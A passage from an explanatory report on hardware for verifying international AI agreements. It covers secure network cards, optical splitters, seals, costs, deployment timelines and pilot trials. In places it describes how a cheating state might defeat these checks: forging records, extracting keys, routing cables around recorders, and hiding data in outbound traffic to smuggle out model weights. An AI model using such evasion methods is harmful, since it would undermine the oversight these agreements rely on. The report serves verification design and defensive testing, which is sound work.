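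Seals and cameras are simpler ways to reveal tampering. Harack and colleagues mention applying glitter in an adhesive and photographing it. The random pattern is very hard to reproduce, so inspectors can compare it with the photograph on their next visit to see whether anyone has disturbed it. Between visits, cameras, acoustic detectors and accelerometers could detect people opening the racks. Petrie and Aarne note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be difficult to tamper with a large share of a data centre's devices undetected.

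The sensors can also leak confidential data. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that measuring an AI chip's power use 1,000 times per second can reveal such data. The Prover would therefore have to limit the precision of any power sensor or keep its readings in a protected system.

Sealed housings also make it harder to address the Prover's fear of a hidden transmitter, because the Prover can't open a card to look inside. It would have to oversee the assembly and take apart a random sample before the other cards went into service. Each replacement card would need the same checks. A card that erased its keys after a false alarm could also cut a server off from its cluster.

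### Three inspections or seven

Extra assurance usually requires extra access, which the Prover may see as a threat. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks compares the problem with the failed negotiations for a complete nuclear test ban in 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections, which would provide assurance but also create opportunities for spying. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. They did not agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

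As War on the Rocks argues, each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, not the result of a scientific calculation. If there were 50 suspicious tremors in a year and one was a secret test, three random inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. Inspectors could improve those odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they still couldn't be certain of finding the test.

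A network card's records create a similar trade-off. In the 1,024-chip example, each card sends about 4.1 GB every four seconds. A Verifier who knew how the developer had divided the model could calculate from this that the model had 70 billion parameters, without reading any gradients. The timing would also reveal how fast training was going, and interruptions might show how often the cluster failed.

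War on the Rocks warns that even narrow reports on compliance could reveal how a laboratory works or how reliable a state's computing is, especially when combined with satellite images and other sources. A rival could also keep the reports and learn more from them later with better AI. Petrie and Aarne's proposal to rerun improved classifiers on old logs carries a similar risk. Keeping the logs longer gives the Verifier more chances to discover cheating, but the logs might also reveal more if they ever left the Prover's site.

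The article proposes requiring "filterability", which means that each side can separate the answer about compliance from other information, and that the inspected side can verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. For example, a sealed computer at the Prover's site could analyse the cards' logs and report only whether the cluster had stayed within its limit. The Verifier would then have to trust that computer as well as the cards. The article says it is still "conjecture" whether such filtering could withstand a hostile state.

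### How much doubt a treaty could accept

Harack and colleagues point out that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. nacicankaya suggests a more practical standard, which is that the expected return from cheating should be negative. If undetected cheating would gain the Prover *G*, detection would cost it *L*, and the chance of detection is *p*, cheating does not pay on average when

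*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

To deter a violation, the chance of detection has to be above 50% if the gain from violating equals the loss from being caught, and above 90% if the gain is nine times the loss. The cards would not have to achieve this alone, because whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might also discover the violation. But if a state believed that a secret training run could give it a permanent advantage over its rivals, it might accept almost any risk of detection.

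War on the Rocks therefore considers a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China could keep developing AI but would have to declare large training runs in advance. It assumes that neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. Such states might accept more doubt than states that had agreed to stop large runs.

The parties would also have to decide how many chips the agreement should cover. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a Verifier should be if a perfect system covers only 80% of the Prover's hardware. If the Prover has 100,000 chips, the 20,000 left uncovered are more than Meta used to train Llama 3.

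Nobody can estimate the chance of detection with much confidence until skilled attackers have tried to defeat the cards. A security certificate would not be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. It also found that chip companies rarely ask leading outside researchers to attack their products, and that companies with bug bounties rarely offer more than $100,000 for a critical hardware flaw. A state might gain far more than that by keeping the flaw secret. Harack and colleagues suggest open designs and substantial rewards for finding flaws. The rewards could increase with each new version.

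The testers should have the full design, plenty of cards and months of physical access, as a Prover would. They would address the Verifier's fear by trying to extract keys and forge records, then reporting how much time and money it took to compromise each additional card. Inspectors would try to identify the altered cards without being told which ones they were. Another team would address the Prover's fear by hiding spying circuits and shutdown commands in some cards, and the Prover's experts would try to find them. The tests should also measure false alarms during months of normal use.

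*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that intelligence agencies or participants in an international competition carry out such attacks after early trials but before mass production. A firmware update can fix some flaws, but flaws in the circuits usually remain for the life of the chip.

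## Fitting the hardware into existing data centres

A card or recorder that survived such attacks would still have to fit into data centres built without it. According to nacicankaya, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the world already has AI chips equivalent to about 15 million H100s. The chips' owners could load new firmware onto the installed network cards, replace the cards, or add recorders to the cables.

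| | New firmware | Replacement card | Splitter and recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per server | A software update | Open the server and swap about eight cards | None inside the server, but fibre work on every tapped link |
| Downtime | A restart | Perhaps two hours, with testing | Minutes per link |
| Cooperation needed | The card's maker | A card maker and usually the server's maker | Often none, though some links need new optical parts |
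| Added delay | Depends on the card's processors | Small if dedicated circuits do the work | Almost none |
| Security | No better than the installed card's | New keys and housing, and the power to block traffic | Both sides can watch it, but it cannot block traffic |

The downtimes are rough judgements, not measurements.

### New firmware on installed cards

Firmware would be the fastest to install. Operators already update their network cards occasionally, and they can do it a few servers at a time without opening the servers.

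Besides secure boot, the card would need rollback protection. Petrie and Aarne explain that a device with this feature keeps a version number in secure memory and accepts only firmware with a higher number. Without it, an owner could reinstall older firmware that has a valid signature but does not record traffic.

A firmware update also cannot make up for inadequate hardware, such as a card with no protected place for a signing key or processors too slow to hash the traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate that specialists would need two to four person-years to find out whether existing cards such as ConnectX and Nitro are suitable. That is a small effort to learn whether the cheapest option would work. Even if the cards proved suitable, they would mainly be useful to a regulator that trusts their maker.

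### Replacing the card

How hard it is to replace a network card depends on the server. Many eight-chip servers hold their network cards in standard PCIe slots, so a technician can easily swap them. Other servers have the network chips on a larger circuit board, and the operator would have to replace the whole board. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 also contains a PCIe switch, which some servers use to connect the AI chips to the main processor. In those servers, a replacement would also have to act as the switch, so it would handle the processor's instructions to the AI chips, which an ordinary network card never receives.

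The labour needed to replace the cards is manageable. A site with 200,000 AI chips, at eight chips per server, has 25,000 servers. If two technicians took two hours to shut down a server, swap its cards and test it, the site would need 100,000 hours of work, or 25 weeks for a team of 100. Each server would be out of service for 0.02% of the year. Running the cluster while some servers have new cards and others still have old ones would be harder.

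The new card has to work with the server's software and the rest of the network. It needs a driver for the server's operating system, support in the library that moves data between AI chips, and direct access to the chips' memory. It also has to adjust its sending rate in step with the other cards when the network is congested. If the site uses InfiniBand, there are very few cards to choose from, because NVIDIA makes almost all current InfiniBand equipment. An operator who wanted another company's card would probably have to replace the switches as well.

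Speed is less of an obstacle in older data centres. The H100 clusters that nacicankaya examines have 400 Gb/s links, while Petrie and Aarne want a new card to handle at least 800 Gb/s. A secure card could therefore be one generation behind and still be fast enough for many installed servers.

Extra circuits also use power. A standard PCIe slot supplies at most 75 watts, which limits what a designer can add to a card without a separate power cable. Across a site, the increase would be modest, since an extra 25 watts per card would be about 2% of the 1,200 watts that Petrie and Aarne give for one NVIDIA B200 chip.

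Cooling could be harder, because a sealed, tamper-responsive housing keeps air out. For AI chips, Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through a metal foam that offers no straight path for a probe, or circulating liquid inside the housing and passing its heat to a second loop outside. Either method should be easier for a network card, which produces much less heat. But in a liquid-cooled rack, the new card would also have to fit a cooling plate shaped for the old one.

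Cloud companies have the most to lose from replacing their network cards, because their security systems may depend on their own cards, as Amazon's system depends on Nitro. Petrie and Aarne think these companies could probably replace such systems with a flexHEG version, but at considerable cost. In servers that have separate cards for AI traffic and for storage and management, the operator could replace only the cards that carry AI traffic. That would preserve the cloud company's existing security system but leave the storage traffic unrecorded.

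### When a card fails

If one card stops working during a training run, the chips in its server can no longer send their gradients, and the chips waiting for them cannot finish the step. After a time limit, the communication software usually reports an error and the job stops. The operator then replaces the server with a spare, reloads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since it was saved. Some software can instead send the traffic through another card in the same server, at a lower speed. A failure does less damage when a finished model is answering questions, because only the copy of the model that uses those chips goes down.

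Even rare failures happen often in large jobs. If each card fails once in 100 years on average, a cluster with 16,000 cards has 160 failures a year, or about 24 during a 54-day run. If each failure stops the run for 20 minutes, the run loses eight hours, or 0.6% of its time. A new card that failed twice as often, or erased its keys whenever a tamper sensor gave a false alarm, could easily double that loss.

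A secure card would also take longer to replace. The spare needs a place in the communication graph and session keys from its partners before it can join the job. If an authority approves each connection, the job also has to wait for that approval. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to return when an operator needs to replace failed hardware. That would be far too slow for a running job, so operators would need a stock of spares that inspectors had already checked and sealed.

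An active recorder at the edge can also interrupt service. nacicankaya estimates that a group of 256 chips could earn $100,000 a day by selling a model's answers. All of that income would stop if the group's only recorder failed, so the operator would want a second one ready to take over.

### How much light a splitter can take

A splitter is easiest to fit on single-mode fibre, which has a glass core about 9 micrometres wide, so light can take only one path through it. Multi-mode fibre has a core about 50 micrometres wide and carries light along many paths. Because the paths differ in length, each pulse spreads out as it travels, which limits one common type of 400 Gb/s link to 100 metres. Operators use multi-mode fibre for short connections because its lasers are cheaper.

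Engineers measure lost light in decibels (dB). If a fraction *f* of the light gets through, the loss is

−10 × log₁₀(*f*) dB.

A splitter that lets 90% of the light continue weakens the signal on the main link by 0.46 dB. nacicankaya allows up to 0.2 dB more for imperfections in the splitter and 0.1 dB for the two places where a technician fuses it into the fibre, for a total loss of up to 0.76 dB.

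The link must have enough margin for the splitter's loss. A common type of 400 Gb/s single-mode link can tolerate 2.7 dB of loss if its connectors reflect more light than they should. Four connectors at 0.35 dB each and 100 metres of fibre use up 1.44 dB, leaving 1.26 dB. The splitter reduces this margin to 0.5 dB. Plugging the splitter into an existing connection would save a technician time compared with fusing it into the fibre, but the extra connector would cut the margin to 0.25 dB.

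nacicankaya concludes that single-mode links between groups of servers can take a splitter that diverts 5 or 10% of the light. On multi-mode links within a group, only a 5% splitter would work, and only if the cables run directly from one device to the other. NVIDIA's standard layout runs them through patch panels, whose extra connectors use up the margin.

The diverted light must also be strong enough to read. Each laser in the 400 Gb/s single-mode link sends out about 1 to 2 milliwatts, so a 10% splitter gives the recorder about 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts. A sensitive receiver that nacicankaya cites needs about 0.11 milliwatts, slightly more than the recorder would get from the weakest lasers. A more sensitive kind, already on sale, needs about 0.06 milliwatts. The next generation of links sends data twice as fast on each lane. The best comparable receiver he found for those links needs about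 0.33 milliwatts, so the recorder would probably have to amplify the light first. No suitable amplifier exists for the wavelength that multi-mode links use.

These calculations describe a typical link, but many links in a data centre are worse. nacicankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which some links received far less light than most. Losing even half a decibel would make some of the weakest links fail, and lasers also dim with age. He expects a measurable rise in failures across a large site. Even a brief interruption on one link can disturb a training job that depends on every chip.

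An operator could avoid the multi-mode problem by using single-mode parts at one level of the network that all the traffic of interest has to pass through. nacicankaya estimates that this would cost about 0.1% of the data centre's total if the operator orders the parts from the start, and about 1% if it has to replace existing ones. The industry is moving to single-mode fibre anyway, as multi-mode reaches its limits at higher speeds.

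### What the hardware would cost

nacicankaya bases his estimates on Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI puts its cost at about $9.3 billion for 200,000 chips, or roughly $12 million for each group of 256. The table adds an estimate for replacing every network card, which is arithmetic from his prices for recording hardware and not a published figure.

| Hardware | Parts for 200,000 chips | Share of $9.3 billion |
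|---|---|---|
| Recorders at the edge | $885,000 | about 0.01% |
| Recorders on the storage network | $27 million to $47 million | 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Sampling recorders between chips | from about $20 million | 0.2 to 1.5% |
| A new network card for every chip (arithmetic) | $1 billion to $2 billion | 11 to 22% |

The edge estimate starts from the 600 Gb/s that such a site might send out and multiplies it by 100 as a safety margin. Recording 60,000 Gb/s takes 150 FPGAs at 400 Gb/s each. Every FPGA needs one transceiver, a device that converts between light and electrical signals, on each side. The total is

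150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000.

Even if the parts cost ten times as much, they would come to only 0.1% of the site.

For storage, nacicankaya assumes the links run at 6% of their capacity on average and plans for twice that, or about 3,000 Gb/s per group. He budgets $15,000 to $30,000 for three to six FPGAs and $20,000 to $30,000 for optical parts. His appendix gives a total of 0.6 to 0.75%, but these parts add up to only 0.3 to 0.5%. The higher range would be about right for a site that also had to buy $40,000 of single-mode transceivers per group. The lower range may be slightly too low, because each FPGA would have to handle 500 to 1,000 Gb/s. At the 400 Gb/s he assumes for the edge, a group would need eight FPGAs, and the total would be 0.5 to 0.6%.

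The cheapest version of the chip-network recorder costs about $25,000 per group, mostly for an optical switch with 256 ports. nacicankaya estimated the switch's price from a 64-port model that sells for about $5,000. The design assumes that each link has one fibre to sample. A common type of 400 Gb/s link spreads its data over four fibres in each direction, so a recorder on one of them would capture only a quarter of each transfer. Using four switches per group instead of one would raise the cost from 0.2% to about 0.5%. Recorders deeper inside the group cost more, largely because the operator may have to replace multi-mode transceivers.

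Nobody sells a secure network card for AI clusters, so the table uses a price range based on nacicankaya's estimates: $5,000 for an FPGA that can process 400 Gb/s, and at most $10,000 for a complete recording unit. At one card per chip, the total is $1 billion to $2 billion. A card with a purpose-built chip could be much cheaper in large numbers. In a new data centre, the operator would have to buy network cards anyway, so the added cost would be only the difference in price between secure and ordinary cards.

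Reversing the arithmetic gives the maximum price of a card. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally accept 1 or 2% in extra costs, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from senior leaders. For this site, 1% allows $465 per card, 5% allows $2,325 and 20% allows $9,300. An FPGA-based card would therefore need exceptional political support, while a purpose-built one might be affordable under ordinary regulation.

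None of these figures includes installation, maintenance or the physical security needed to stop an owner from running a cable around the recorder. The edge estimate also leaves out the Prover's data storage. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site of this size might have to store up to 2,520 petabytes of edge traffic a year. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, the drives would cost about $50 million, more than 50 times as much as the recorders, although compression could reduce this considerably.

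### Recorders in financial trading

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists two ways to obtain suitable taps: designing new ones or identifying existing technology. The obvious place to look for existing technology is financial trading, where several companies besides Arista sell recorders.

nacicankaya describes a recorder called the NeoTap X, made by LDA, that captures a 100 Gb/s link at full speed. It marks the time of each packet to within 100 trillionths of a second and holds 60 terabytes of data. Napatech sells FPGA-based network cards that can capture two 200 Gb/s links without losing a packet. Neox sells taps for links of up to 400 Gb/s, with one-way connections that prevent anyone from sending data back into the network. These are his summaries of the products, not results from independent tests.

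A trading recorder can keep everything because the regulator is allowed to read it, but a Verifier in an AI data centre is not. A Verifier's recorder also has to handle much heavier traffic. A continuously busy 100 Gb/s link would fill the NeoTap X's 60 terabytes in 80 minutes, and a 400 Gb/s link would fill it in 20. Deutsche Börse uses dozens of recording devices, while the chip network in nacicankaya's example has as many links as chips, or 200,000 in a site like Colossus 1. Trading equipment is therefore closest to what a Verifier would need at the edge, where a few fast recorders could cover the whole site.

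### Months or years

Published timelines for the different routes vary by years, partly because they measure different things.

| Route | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into new AI chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Design, and replacement of older chips (Petrie and Aarne) |
| A secure network card or new firmware | 2 to 4 years | Development and deployment, if integration is easy (Petrie and Aarne) |
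| Devices outside the AI chip | Perhaps several months | Design, production and installation (Harack and colleagues) |

The "several months" figure is the least certain of these, because Harack and colleagues give no schedule for it. They expect verification of data-centre rules as a whole to take a few years.

For edge recorders, a schedule of several months is ambitious but conceivable. Cankaya and colleagues' proposed demonstration should take only a few months. The 150 or so FPGAs for a large site are standard products, and technicians could install that many recorders in weeks. Security is the doubtful part, because outside specialists would need time to attack the design and engineers would need time to fix the flaws they found. If building, attacking and fixing took three or four months each, and production and installation another three, the first site would have trustworthy recorders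 after about a year.

A new network card could not be ready by 2027, the target Petrie and Aarne set. They estimate that designing an open Guarantee Processor block would take 10 to 40 person-years, so a team of ten would need one to four years. A chip maker would then have to build the block into a card and manufacture it, and swapping the cards at one large site could take another 25 weeks. Their estimate of two to four years for the project looks optimistic, and even at that pace, a project that began in late 2026 would finish between late 2028 and late 2030. AI chips with the same features would displace older ones between 2030 and 2034.

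A lack of money is unlikely to hold such a project back. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a serious outside effort would cost $10 million to $100 million, and the upper figure is about 1% of what Colossus 1 cost. They say the main uncertainty is how easily the parts would work with current hardware and large AI jobs.

A limited supply of optical switches could delay recorders on the chip network. With one switch for every 256 chips, the equivalent of 15 million H100s would need about 58,600 switches. nacicankaya reports that manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and that one forecast expected more than 50,000 a year by 2029. Epoch AI expects the stock of chips to reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2027, which would need about 390,000 switches, or nearly eight years of production at the rate forecast for 2029. nacicankaya thinks manufacturers could expand if customers ordered more,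 since forecasts for the market have already risen. He would therefore allow several months or a year for adding storage recorders, and several years for the chip network.

### A first trial

The published work includes designs and cost estimates for a recorder in an AI data centre, but no results from one in use. In April 2026, nacicankaya was still calling for a working prototype, which he thought a team could build at small scale from standard parts. He thanks the engineering company Amodo Design for advice on taps and for starting its own research, but reports no findings from that research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that AI companies could volunteer for pilots or run them with government AI security institutes.

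nacicankaya would begin with a cluster that only answers questions, so the trial could start with an edge recorder on one 256-chip group. The recorder's count of bytes should match the counts from the network switches, even at the busiest times. The operator should then try to reproduce a random selection of hashes from its stored data. Every failure needs an explanation, because a Verifier could not tell an honest operator's lost packet from a dishonest one's missing evidence.

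The trial should also record what kinds of traffic leave the site. nacicankaya had no real data on this, so his estimates of how much data a cheat could hide in that traffic are informed guesses. He thinks strict rules on formatting and timing might reduce the hidden data to about 100 bits per second. At that rate, smuggling out a 1-terabyte model would take more than 2,500 years. If ordinary maintenance traffic could hide a million bits per second, it would take about three months.

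Splitters need a longer trial on many more links. Suppose a link normally suffers one interruption a year and a splitter raises that by 20%. Over three months, 256 links without splitters would have about 64 interruptions, and 256 with splitters about 77. That difference could easily be chance. To detect a 20% increase reliably, the operator would need about seven times as many links, or the same links for almost two years. The sample should include old and weak links, since a splitter is most likely to break those.

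The operator could first install replacement cards in a few servers running the same training job as neighbouring servers. It should compare the two groups' time per training step, average and slowest transfer times, power use and number of stopped jobs. It should also time each swap from shutdown to the first successful training step, because the estimate of two hours per server is only a guess. If each swap takes two technicians, every extra hour per server adds 50,000 hours of work across 25,000 servers.
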